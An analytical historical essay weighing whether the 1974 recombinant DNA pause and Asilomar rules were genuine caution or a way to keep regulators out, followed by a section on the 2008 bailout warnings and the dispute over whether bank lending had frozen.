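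By Wednesday the scientists had spent most of their time describing experiments. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, was one of the organisers, and her husband Daniel, a lawyer, had brought a panel of lawyers. One of them, Alexander Capron, later said that the Singers had privately asked him to shake things up. That evening he told the scientists that society should decide how much risk was acceptable and that academic freedom gave nobody a right to injure others. Another, Roger Dworkin, explained that the victims of an accident could sue both the researcher and the university, and that juries would decide the cases. He added that federal law required workplaces to be free of hazards, not "reasonably free" of them.

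Capron also warned that "any appearance of self-serving" would cost scientists the public's goodwill. The organising committee worked through the night on a statement. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started. If so, fear of outside control helped produce the agreement, but it can't explain why Berg had stopped his own experiment more than three years earlier.

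On Thursday morning a large majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. In the final vote, only four or five people opposed the statement as a whole, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording.

### How the settlement worked

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It defined four levels. Minimal containment meant ordinary good practice, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench. Low containment added restricted access and a ban on pipetting by mouth. Moderate containment added gloves and low air pressure to keep air from flowing out of the room. High containment added airlocks, showers and treatment of air and waste.

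At the meeting, the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted the more original idea of weakening the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. Bacteria that couldn't survive in the gut would do no harm even if a careless researcher let them escape. The higher levels of containment required such bacteria as well as special rooms.

| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Settlement of February 1975 |
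|---|---|---|
| DNA exchanged between bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Allowed, unless it created new resistance or toxins | Usually minimal containment |
| DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals | Weigh carefully | Usually low containment, with the safest bacteria available |
| DNA from mammals and birds | Weigh carefully | Moderate containment and weakened bacteria |
| DNA from animal viruses | Defer | Moderate containment, usually with weakened bacteria |
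| New antibiotic resistance in human pathogens | Defer | Moderate or high containment |
| Toxin genes | Defer | Defer |
| DNA from highly dangerous microbes | No separate rule | Defer |
| More than 10 litres of culture that could make a harmful product | No separate rule | Defer |

The settlement allowed much of the research that the letter had paused, including work with tumour viruses, but it was stricter about cloning mammalian DNA. In July 1974 a researcher who wanted to clone mouse DNA only had to think carefully first, whereas the settlement required the use of weakened bacteria that other scientists were still developing. Organisers who simply wanted to get back to work would have had little reason to add that condition.

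Berg and colleagues admitted in their statement that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". The four containment levels therefore looked more exact than the available knowledge justified. Because of this, the scientists called their rules provisional, asked for regular reassessment, and proposed research on how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory.

### What the scientists gave up, and what they kept

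Berg made his most convincing sacrifice in 1971, when his laboratory led the field but held back. In the meantime, Cohen and Boyer cloned their plasmids. In October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, helped them clone frog DNA, the first animal DNA copied in bacteria. Berg learned of it only afterwards. Yi says that the experiment upset Berg and that his group lost its priority because of it. Berg held back before any public pause could win him credit, which is good evidence that he was sincere.

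The 1974 pause is weaker evidence that Paul Berg acted against his own interests. By then his group had lost the race to clone a gene, and a general halt to tumour-virus work would hold back his rivals as well as him. The pause lasted only about seven months, and he kept his standing in the field, winning a Nobel Prize in 1980.

Mertz lost more, because she might have been the first person to clone a gene. In 1977 she said she had wanted nothing more to do with recombinant DNA and thought society should decide how to use such discoveries. Much later she told the Science History Institute that it had been "a little distressing" to have others halt her project. Both accounts may be true, but her decision was not entirely voluntary, since she was a graduate student and gave up the experiment after her supervisor had received an angry telephone call.

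In return, researchers kept control of the rules. The academy had given the problem to a committee of researchers in the field, and the committee's chairman chose who attended the meeting. The day after the meeting ended, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the agreement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fredrickson directed NIH when it replaced these rules with fuller guidelines in 1976, so he is not a neutral historian of these events, but his account includes the critics' objections. Members of Congress later drafted bills to regulate the research anyway, and historians still disagree about whether the scientists meant to keep legislators out.

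### The patent

Commercial interest in the research began before the pause. In May 1974 The New York Times reported that bacteria carrying human genes might one day make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who managed patents at Stanford, read the article and contacted Berg and Cohen. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, but Reimers persuaded him that the university shouldn't leave all the profit to private industry. Cohen submitted a formal description of the invention on 24 June, a month before *Science* printed the letter he had signed. In November, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent naming him and Boyer as the inventors. It could not wait for the meeting because the legal deadline was about to pass.

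A patent owner profits when people use the technique widely, so Cohen and Boyer had a financial reason to call it safe, and their stake doesn't explain the alarm. The patent gave Stanford an interest in a short pause and tolerable rules. Yi describes Stanford officials worrying about how it would look to seek a patent while its own scientists were telling everyone else to go slow.

Accounts differ about when Berg found out about the patent. Yi says Reimers approached him in 1974. The Science History Institute says he learned of the application only a few weeks before the meeting and, according to Cobb, was furious. He may have heard about the idea in 1974 but not learned of the filing until later. He certainly knew before the meeting opened, because Morrow wrote to him about the patent on 23 January 1975. Morrow and Robert Helling, another of Cohen's co-authors, had refused to sign away their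 claims to be inventors.

Few of the other participants knew about the patent application. Helling asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Berg feared that publicity would derail the talks on safety, and he was probably right. But the participants were about to vote on rules for a technique that Stanford hoped to own, and most of them could not take that interest into account because they didn't know about it. Richard Danzig's listeners were in the same position when he briefed them on anthrax without mentioning his directorship. The organisers did not mention the patent in their published statement either, though they promised that safer bacteria would be "freely available to all interested investigators".

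Cohen said that any money would go to the university and that he would gain nothing. Stanford also argued that a patent would make the technique safer, because the university could refuse a licence to anyone who might misuse it. At a symposium in June 1976, Cohen said that companies would have to follow the NIH guidelines to get a licence. This condition had some merit, since the guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money. But Reimers had started with the financial opportunity, and in August 1974 he had admitted to an NIH official that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint, not patent rights. Cohen told Reimers in 1976 that he would not object if Stanford dropped the patent.

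### The race to clone insulin

In April 1976 Boyer and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA. They soon had two serious rivals in the race to produce human insulin: Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard.

Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, cloned rat insulin DNA in a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. Yi reports that Ullrich had confused approval with certification. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones until early March, and only later destroyed them. It then published a successful experiment with a certified plasmid. Some people doubted the published account because the laboratory had finished the work only three weeks after the certification. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed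 almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Stanford's proposed licences could not have prevented this breach, because they were for companies and it happened in a university. The scientists' restraint, which Reimers had called the main safeguard, also failed once being first was worth a lot of money. The original mistake may have been innocent, but carrying on for a month after discovering it was not. Nobody seems to have been harmed.

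Genentech found a legal way around the guidelines, which were strictest for natural DNA from humans and other mammals because an unknown fragment might contain a virus. Cloning natural human insulin DNA required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so Boyer hired chemists in February 1977 to build the gene from scratch. A synthetic gene contained only the sequence its makers had chosen, so the main worry behind the guidelines did not apply. Genentech's scientists and their partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with the firm.

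Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar, so Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, probably profited from the rules that followed it. But he can't have signed it for that advantage, because he didn't turn to synthetic genes until almost three years later, after he had seen the rules disrupt other laboratories' work. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists he hired, said the controversy had changed their plan.

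## Was the recombinant DNA pause meant to keep regulators out?

Congress has never passed a law specifically to control recombinant DNA research. The biologists who called for the pause in 1974 later wrote the safety rules themselves, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of their work, made the rules a condition of its grants. Critics see this as a way to prevent stricter rules. Defenders think the biologists were afraid of an accident and did not foresee the political fight that followed.

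### How the definition of the problem chose the judges

Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) and Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) both point out that the organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept to laboratory accidents and left out the questions recombinant DNA raised about altering human beings, making weapons and owning living things. That choice also settled who was qualified to answer, since a senator's opinion counts as much as a biologist's on whether anyone should alter human heredity, but counts for little on whether a bacterium can survive in the gut.

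*CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that scientists narrow the debate to the risks they know best, so that everyone else has to defer to them. Anyone who then raises a wider question seems to have misunderstood the science, when they may just disagree about what is worth doing. The essay also argues that for many American biomedical researchers, showing that they could regulate themselves was "a tactic for avoiding premature legislative intervention". It quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

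The historian Charles Weiner began interviewing the scientists within months of the meeting. He questioned their example in *Is self-regulation enough today?* (1999), and in 2001 he wrote again about the public's role in such decisions.

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately limited the agenda to safety. One of the few non-scientists there brought many of the meeting's leaders back 25 years later. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, he reports their consensus that the meeting had succeeded only because it kept to safety. But the organisers may have limited the agenda simply to make agreement possible, rather than to keep regulators out.

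### Three claims of rising strength

People who call the pause preemptive may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the scientists' actions kept legislators out. A stronger claim is that the scientists welcomed this result, and the strongest is that they acted for that purpose.

| Claim | Best evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It kept legislators out | Congress passed no law, and NIH stayed in charge | The alarm itself provoked the bills |
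| The scientists welcomed this | Many preferred their own rules to outside ones | Many also accepted that government would have a role |
| They acted in order to produce it | Lawyers warned them of outside control the night before they voted | Berg had stopped his own experiment in 1971, when no one was threatening to regulate it |

The first claim treats two actions with opposite effects as one. Raising the alarm drew far more political attention than silence would have. But once the alarm was public, having rules ready probably made a law less likely. The scientists may therefore have kept legislators out of a controversy they had started.

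There is good evidence for the second claim, at least for those who voted in February 1975. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, written about ten years later, describes the winning side as people who thought the dangers demanded restrictions, or who at least much preferred their own guidelines to outside regulation. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says more bluntly that participants accepted rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones. Berg wrote in 2008 that Asilomar had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health".

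Fear of legislation could also be a reason to reject the rules, as it apparently was for Joshua Lederberg. And not everyone wanted to keep the government out. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) reports that scientists broadly agreed in 1972–73 that the public would trust their work only if they accepted some explicit government regulation of laboratories. Seeking the public's trust was partly self-interested, but it is a different aim from avoiding regulation.

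To prove the third claim, a historian would need evidence such as a private letter from before July 1974 in which the scientists who called for the pause discuss heading off a law. Donald Fredrickson's detailed history cites no such letter. People seldom write such things down, but this controversy left an unusually large number of records. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright says genetic engineering may be the best-documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory, thanks to photocopiers and American open-government laws.

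The public letter of 1974 gives evidence for both answers. It asked NIH, a government agency, to take charge of assessing the hazards, which people trying to keep the government out would be unlikely to do. But NIH was also the friendliest regulator the signers could have chosen, since it paid for their research and relied on scientists to judge which proposals deserved money.

### The case that concern came first

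Since 1945, American biologists had taken large sums of public money while largely governing themselves. Fredrickson thinks they put that arrangement at risk when they announced that their work might be dangerous. Peterson notes that the government already had binding safety rules for radioactive materials, tumour viruses and research on human subjects. But it was not threatening to write any for gene splicing. People usually adopt preemptive rules in response to a threat of regulation, and here that threat came mostly after the scientists raised the alarm.

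Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate might lead to harmful restrictions on all research, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). The request was very unusual. Fogelman, a lawyer, observed that governments rarely regulate scientific research and that scientists ask them to even more rarely.

More recently, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) defended the scientists in *Self-Regulation of Science*, a study of how the first NIH guidelines came about. They credit the scientists with genuine concern for public health and a willingness to pause exciting experiments. They also praise the scientists' openness to outsiders, which they call unprecedented and never repeated since. The praise for openness goes too far, because Berg chose the guests and reporters had to hold their stories until the meeting ended. The point about concern is stronger, given what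 Berg gave up in 1971.

Fredrickson's argument is weaker for 1975 than for 1971. Before the Asilomar vote, the lawyers had warned about outside control, and David Baltimore had reminded the participants that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to. Some who voted for the rules may have cared mainly about keeping control, even if Berg had first acted out of fear.

### The guidelines and the companies they did not bind

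NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They kept the Asilomar principle of matching containment to risk and banned the deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment, which the Asilomar statement had not covered. The guidelines bound universities, which depended on NIH money, but not companies that used their own money.

A committee of federal agencies looked for existing laws that might close this gap. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) says the committee concluded that no law or combination of laws covered all the research. The workplace safety act required employers to protect staff from "recognized hazards", but nobody could say whether recombinant DNA was one. The act also exempted states as employers, and therefore many public universities. A new law on toxic chemicals exempted substances made for scientific experiments.

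NIH had no power over private companies, and only Congress could give anyone that power, so there was an industry-wide gap. One might expect such a gap if the scientists mainly wanted to avoid a law, but it also gave those who wanted the same precautions everywhere a reason to support legislation. The scientists' response to the bills of 1977 is therefore a better test of their motives than the gap itself.

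### What the citizens of Cambridge decided

The first serious challenge came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, asked whether its scientists might produce a monster. The council held a hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. Two weeks later, the council voted for a three-month halt and a review board of local residents.

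The board included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. Distillations reports that its members visited laboratories at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. On their advice, Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. The law allowed the research and largely made the NIH guidelines binding within the city.

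The residents' near-agreement with the scientists' rules is some evidence that the rules were reasonable, although the residents had to learn the subject largely from people in the field. If the scientists had written the rules to suit themselves, a suspicious panel of outsiders with months to examine them should have found more to change. But the board also showed that non-scientists could judge the question after a few months' study, which undermines the best excuse for leaving them out of Asilomar. The residents' law applied to everyone in Cambridge, including companies, which the guidelines did not cover.

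### The bills of 1977

Several members of Congress wanted to do the same nationally, and by 1978 they had introduced 16 bills. In 1977, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed making the scientists' rules, the NIH guidelines, compulsory for everyone, with fines of up to $50,000 and possible imprisonment. Senator Kennedy's proposal that year would have taken rule-making away from the scientists and given it to a national commission of eleven people, most of them non-scientists, which would also have licensed laboratories.

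The scientists fought the legislation. The annual Gordon Conference on nucleic acids had first asked for an inquiry into the hazards in 1973. In the summer of 1977, 137 of its participants signed a letter warning Congress against unnecessarily restrictive laws. Berg told Congress that attempts to govern "the content and methods of scientific enquiry" would stifle creativity and discourage young researchers. Kennedy eventually withdrew his support for his own bill under pressure from scientists, and Congress lost interest. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the scientific community also tried to appease its critics by putting a few public representatives on the NIH advisory committee, who probably did not have much influence.

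Berg had a reasonable objection to one kind of law. When a California legislator implied that Berg supported a state bill to permanently adopt rules at least as strict as NIH's, Berg wrote back that he was "unalterably opposed" to it. The Asilomar rules were provisional, and he thought a law would fix in place guesses made in 1975 just as better evidence was arriving. But Congress could have written a law that let an agency revise the rules every year, so this objection does not explain opposition to every bill. His testimony about creativity defended scientists' independence however risky the research turned out to be.

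By 1977, leading scientists were openly trying to keep legislators out, and they succeeded. But this doesn't show what they wanted in 1974, because by then they had spent three years in public hearings and had come to think the danger was much smaller.

### Did the rules relax because scientists had learned something?

NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, especially for experiments with *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. *Distillations* says the guidelines stopped being mandatory the following year, but Fredrickson, who directed NIH until 1981, said in 1991 that they still governed both public and private research.

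If scientists were learning, the rules would have loosened first where there was new evidence, and some of the people who had been most worried would have changed their minds. If they were returning to their own interests, the rules would have loosened as soon as the political danger passed, whatever the experiments showed.

Much of the early evidence concerned K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Roy Curtiss, who in 1974 had asked for tighter limits than Berg's, spent much of the next two years breeding a version that would die outside the laboratory. The work persuaded him that K-12 was unlikely to cause disease, and he told NIH so in April 1977. That June, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. They had expertise that Asilomar had lacked, and many had no gene-splicing work of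 their own to protect.

The best-known experiment came close to testing the accident that Robert Pollack had feared when he telephoned Berg in 1971. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led a team that put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into K-12, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected mice with them. The team published its results in 1979. Polyoma itself infects mice at very low doses, but bacteria carrying a single copy of its DNA infected none of the mice. Some preparations with two linked copies of the viral DNA did cause infections, though far less readily than the virus did, and critics took this as a sign that the risk was small but not zero.

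Basic research also made some of the original fears less plausible. In 1977 two groups, led by Richard Roberts and Philip Sharp, who had both been at Asilomar, discovered that the genes of animals and their viruses often contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove. A bacterium that picked up such a gene usually couldn't make a working protein from it. Grace (2015) adds in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, so the new combinations were less novel than people had thought.

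Wright doubts that science alone settled the matter. Her chapters on this period include "Defusing the Controversy" and "Derailing Legislation". She argues that scientists concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, which was the public's greatest fear and fairly easy to rule out. They paid less attention to laboratory workers and to bacteria other than K-12. She also emphasises the influence of industry and of competition between countries.

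Berg's own evidence shows why her doubts deserve attention. In February 1978 he drafted a letter, never published, saying that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". Suppose that each study had the same chance *p* of causing harm that someone would notice. The chance of seeing none in 250 studies is

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰,

which is still 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. A record of 250 harmless studies can't rule out a rate a little below one in eighty. Nor could anyone have expected to see a cancer that takes twenty years to develop. The letter was weak evidence by itself, and he was lobbying when he wrote it.

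Britain also relaxed its controls, even though its advisory body on genetic manipulation included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, who would be the first people harmed by an accident and did not publish research. This reduces the suspicion of self-interest but does not remove it, because the union members might have deferred to the scientists, and British companies faced the same foreign rivals as American ones.

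What happened after NIH relaxed containment is better evidence than anything available in 1978. If strict containment had been preventing harm, accidents should have followed. NIH was already funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects by 1980, and the work has since become routine in laboratories worldwide without producing the epidemics people feared. The preparedness paradox is therefore a much weaker objection here than it was for Y2K. Fredrickson objects to using later safety to judge the people of 1975, and he is right that it doesn't settle whether their caution was reasonable. But the record is still good evidence that most of the danger they imagined did not exist.

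What scientists learned therefore explains most of the change in the rules, particularly for K-12. Their self-interest probably affected how fast the change came and which evidence they thought sufficient. They had based the strictest rules on guesswork. Removing those rules suited them, and they did so after incomplete experiments.

### The signatories who changed their minds

James Watson turned against the alarm before any of this evidence existed. In January 1973 he had objected to Francis Black's remark about accepting five or ten deaths, because the victims might have nothing to do with the research. At Asilomar, seven months after signing the letter, he called for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed. He told the meeting that nobody could even measure the risks, but that was also true when he signed.

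By 1977 Watson was calling the pause "a silly emotional response" and a "tactical mistake", and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. His regret suggests that the alarm had burdened scientists more than he expected, so it probably wasn't a successful plan to protect their freedom. It could still have been a plan that backfired. His regret also doesn't show that the alarm was insincere, since his complaint was that scientists had been too afraid. He may have been right about the size of the danger, but he reached that view without the evidence that later supported it.

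Berg was less definite when a television interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. He said it had been the right thing to do "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again. Being proud of Asilomar was easier a few years later, when he had a Nobel Prize and the field was thriving. In old age he said that he and his colleagues had been amateurs who "bungled things" but had built something. His doubts in 1977 are more informative than his later pride, because he expressed them while the controversy was still consuming his working life.

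### What the fiftieth anniversary added

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University and one of the organisers, told them that people remember the first meeting as a model of responsible self-government, a needless injury to science, or a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape oversight. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that Campos did not choose among these views and asked the participants to draw on a different spirit, that of meeting face to face.

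Hurlbut was more critical in an essay for *Science* that January, part of which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced. He argued that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect researchers' independence in the short run but eventually produces distrust. If he is right, the scientists succeeded in preempting Congress but later lost public trust. Critics on his side mainly cite the dispute over genetically modified crops, because the participants at Asilomar had never considered releasing organisms on purpose. The link is plausible but hard to prove, because European consumers also had other reasons to distrust officials on food in the 1990s, such as mad cow disease.

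Cobb shows that the narrow agenda also left out biological weapons and patents. The Soviet Union had recently begun its secret biological weapons programme, and some of its delegates at Asilomar were involved in it. The other participants did not know this, and discussing weapons would probably not have led the delegates to confess. He also thinks that if Stanford's patent application had become public before or during the meeting, people would have seen self-regulation as a way of getting rich quick, though this is a judgement about appearances rather than motives.

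Some critics thought the 2025 meeting confirmed their suspicions. One participant wrote for GMWatch, a campaign site opposed to genetically modified crops, that researchers fifty years earlier had advocated self-regulation to preempt government oversight. The writer also heard a scientist in 2025 say, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". That scientist's remark is hardly evidence of Berg's motives in 1974.

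The new meeting produced 27 documents called entreaties, each of which could be published if any tenth of the participants endorsed it. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares them with the 1975 statement using the distinction in philosophy of language between commissives, which bind the speaker as a promise does, and directives, which ask somebody else to act. In 1975 the scientists promised to restrict their own experiments, and NIH could turn that promise into a rule for everyone it funded. The 2025 entreaties mostly asked regulators, funders and other researchers to act, and signing one did not require anyone to change an experiment.

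## Warnings of financial collapse in the 2008 bailout debate

The biologists of 1974 asked mainly for delay. In September 2008 the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, warned that the financial system was in danger of collapse and asked Congress for $700 billion within days. Much of the money would go to banks that might have failed without it. Unlike warnings about viruses and the climate, their warning could also help cause the harm it described, because frightening people about banks can make banks fail.

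### How a run brings down sound banks too

Banks borrow much of their money for days or weeks and lend it out for years, which works only while their own lenders keep renewing the loans. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of debts, $50 billion of which falls due this week. It is solvent by $10 billion. If its lenders all refuse to renew, it must raise $50 billion at once, and buyers who know it is desperate will pay only 80 cents on the dollar. It has to sell assets worth $62.5 billion, which leaves it with $37.5 billion of assets and $40 billion of debts. The bank is now insolvent, and its hurried sales have pushed down the prices of assets that other banks own.

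It can be rational for lenders to behave like this. Suppose a lender earns 0.1% more in a month by lending to a bank than by holding government debt, but would lose 40% of the money if the bank failed. The lender does better to withdraw once the chance of failure that month exceeds about 0.25% (0.1 ÷ 40). Since the lender can't easily tell a sound bank from an unsound one, it withdraws from both.

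By 2008 deposit insurance protected most ordinary savers, and the lenders who rushed to pull out their money were mainly professionals. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. SIGTARP's *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the special inspector general's office that Congress created to oversee the rescue, describes what followed. The Reserve Primary Fund had to write off about $785 million of Lehman's debt, and investors, who had treated the fund as almost as safe as cash, rushed to withdraw their money. Other funds hoarded cash in case they faced the same problem, which deprived banks and industrial companies of a basic source of short-term loans. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurance company AIG, which could no longer cover the losses it had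 insured other financial firms against.

### The warnings and the three-page proposal

On 18 September Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, met the leaders of Congress in private. The New York Times later reported that Bernanke told them that if they did nothing, "we may not have an economy on Monday".

Two days later Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal. It would have let him buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets, and it provided that his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". A Treasury spokeswoman told Forbes that the department had not based the figure on any particular data and had just wanted "a really large number".

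In public the two men were more restrained. Paulson (2008), in *Testimony by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr*, told a House committee on 24 September that credit markets had frozen the week before and that even some companies outside finance had struggled to fund their normal operations. He expected "a continuing series of financial institution failures" without the programme. He insisted that the $700 billion was not spending, because the government would eventually resell what it bought and should lose much less than it had paid.

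In his prepared text for the Senate the day before, *Statement of Ben S. Bernanke*, Bernanke (2008) warned only of what might follow if markets did not improve for a long time. He went further when a senator questioned him. Iowa State Daily's *Bernanke* quotes him as predicting that without a plan people would lose jobs, more families would lose their homes and the economy would shrink. Marketplace's *Bernanke walks fine line in Congress* (2008) said he had to be careful how dire he made his forecast sound.

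Bankers had even more reason to be careful, because a bank can bring about its own failure by announcing that it is close to failing. John Mack, who ran the investment bank Morgan Stanley, told his staff in a memo that fear and rumours controlled the market and that short sellers, who bet on falling prices, were driving down the company's shares. Regulators temporarily banned the short selling of financial shares that week. Others spoke through lobby groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, which warned members of Congress that Americans would not tolerate those who stood by and let a calamity happen.

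The investor Warren Buffett gave the bluntest warning. On 24 September he called the crisis an economic Pearl Harbor on television and urged Congress to pass the plan. The day before, he had agreed to put $5 billion into the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and he said openly that it would be a mistake to buy anything if the government was going to walk away. He stood to gain a lot if Congress believed him, but viewers knew this, and he had risked the money before the vote.

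On 29 September the House rejected an expanded version of the bill by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 7% that day. The Senate passed a further revision on 1 October by 74 to 25. The House passed that version on 3 October by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it within hours. The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP.

### What the warners stood to gain

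The weakest banks' survival was at stake, and stronger ones stood to lose money if the weak ones couldn't pay them. For Paulson and Bernanke, the most obvious gain was authority. Few American officials have ever asked for so much money with so little supervision, though Congress added oversight before approving the money.

Paulson had also run Goldman Sachs until 2006. He sold about $500 million of its shares when he joined the government, so he no longer profited when the price rose, but many of his friends and former colleagues did. He had promised to stay out of matters involving the firm, but obtained a waiver on 17 September 2008. The waiver became public only in 2009, when The New York Times also reported that he had spoken to Goldman's chief executive two dozen times in the week of the AIG rescue. Goldman later received $12.9 billion that AIG owed it and $10 billion of TARP capital.

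None of this proves that he favoured Goldman. A Treasury secretary in a banking crisis has to talk to the heads of large banks, and the programme also rescued Goldman's competitors. But members of Congress should have known about the waiver when they were deciding whether to trust him with $700 billion, just as officials should have known about Richard Danzig's directorship when he briefed them on anthrax.

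Both men also had reputations to protect, because they had let Lehman fail nine days before they testified in the House. In a statement released with Paulson's, Bernanke told the committee that they had declined to commit public money to Lehman and that investors had had time to prepare for its failure. He and Paulson later gave SIGTARP a different explanation, that Lehman lacked the collateral the Federal Reserve needed to help. Bernanke told an official inquiry in 2010 that he regretted not being more straightforward at the time. He had worried that admitting the government was powerless would damage confidence.

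Bernanke's and Paulson's earlier work suggests that they believed the warning. In 1983, before he held any office, Bernanke published a paper arguing that bank failures had deepened the Great Depression by cutting off credit. Paulson told the House that the Treasury had analysed its programme for months, and a memo from April 2008 confirms it. In the memo, two of his officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, outlined an emergency plan to buy $500 billion of mortgage assets. Governments are supposed to plan for emergencies, and Paulson did not ask for the money in April, so the existence of a plan does not show that officials were waiting for an excuse to use it.

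### Had bank lending fallen?

In *Facts and Myths about the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Chari, Christiano and Kehoe (2008) found no sign of the fall in bank lending that a credit freeze should have caused. They used figures up to 15 October and published the paper through the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis on the 21st. They tested three claims that officials and journalists had been repeating: that banks had sharply cut their lending to companies and individuals, that banks had almost stopped lending to each other, and that companies outside finance could no longer sell commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, except at extraordinary rates. They found that the totals supported none of these claims, and called them myths.

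They asked officials to say exactly what had gone wrong in the market, produce hard evidence of it, and show why this intervention would repair it, though they did not deny that there was a financial crisis. The Minneapolis Fed was part of the system that Bernanke led, so they had nothing obvious to gain from contradicting him.

Four economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston replied three weeks later in *Looking Behind the Aggregates* (Cohen-Cole, Duygan-Bump and colleagues, 2008). They agreed that the totals showed no decline but argued that the totals were the wrong measure. Banks normally sold many of their loans to investors. When investors stopped buying, the loans stayed on the banks' books and made lending look healthier than it was. Companies were also borrowing on credit lines, which are a bank's earlier promises to lend up to a fixed limit on fixed terms. A bank has to honour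 such a promise even if it would refuse the same company a new loan.

A small example shows how this can hide a collapse in new lending. The amount that borrowers owe at the end of a month is

loans at the start + new loans + borrowing on old credit lines − repayments.

The figures below are invented.

| $ billion | Normal month | Crisis month |
|---|---|---|
| Loans at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
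| New loans | +50 | +20 |
| Borrowing on old credit lines | +20 | +60 |
| Repayments | −70 | −70 |
| Loans at the end | 1,000 | 1,010 |

New lending has fallen by 60%, but total lending has risen by 1%. A company with an old credit line has plenty of cash, but one that applies for a loan this month will probably be turned away.

Cohen-Cole and colleagues had similar objections to the other totals. The figure for loans between banks left out loans to securities dealers and did not separate overnight loans from longer ones. They had heard that much of this market had shrunk to overnight loans backed by government debt, and they could show that banks were hoarding cash. In the commercial paper market, companies with the best credit ratings could still borrow, but those rated one step lower were struggling. They admitted that they could not tell from their charts whether banks were refusing to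 lend or customers no longer wanted to borrow.

*Bank lending during the financial crisis of 2008* (Ivashina and Scharfstein, 2010) used better data, from a database of individual large loans, mostly shared by several lenders, that made it possible to count new loans separately. New lending peaked at $701.5 billion in the second quarter of 2007. It fell to $281.4 billion in the third quarter of 2008, then another 47% to $150.2 billion in the fourth. Meanwhile, business loans on American banks' books rose by about $100 billion in the weeks after Lehman failed.

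They also searched news reports and company filings and found 34 cases of companies drawing on their credit lines between mid-August and December, for a total of $26.8 billion. They found no such announcements in the three months before. General Motors took $3.4 billion, and the utility Duke Energy took $1 billion although it already had about that much in cash. Many of these companies joined the run as borrowers, explaining that they wanted the money in hand while they could still get it.

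Ivashina and Scharfstein compared banks to test whether they were refusing to lend or customers had stopped asking. If the recession had simply reduced demand, a bank's own sources of money should have made little difference. Banks that relied heavily on short-term lenders cut the number of new loans by 49%, while banks with plenty of deposits cut it by 21%. Banks that had shared many credit lines with Lehman also cut more, because their customers now depended on them for Lehman's portion. The economists acknowledged that they couldn't completely rule out differences in demand.

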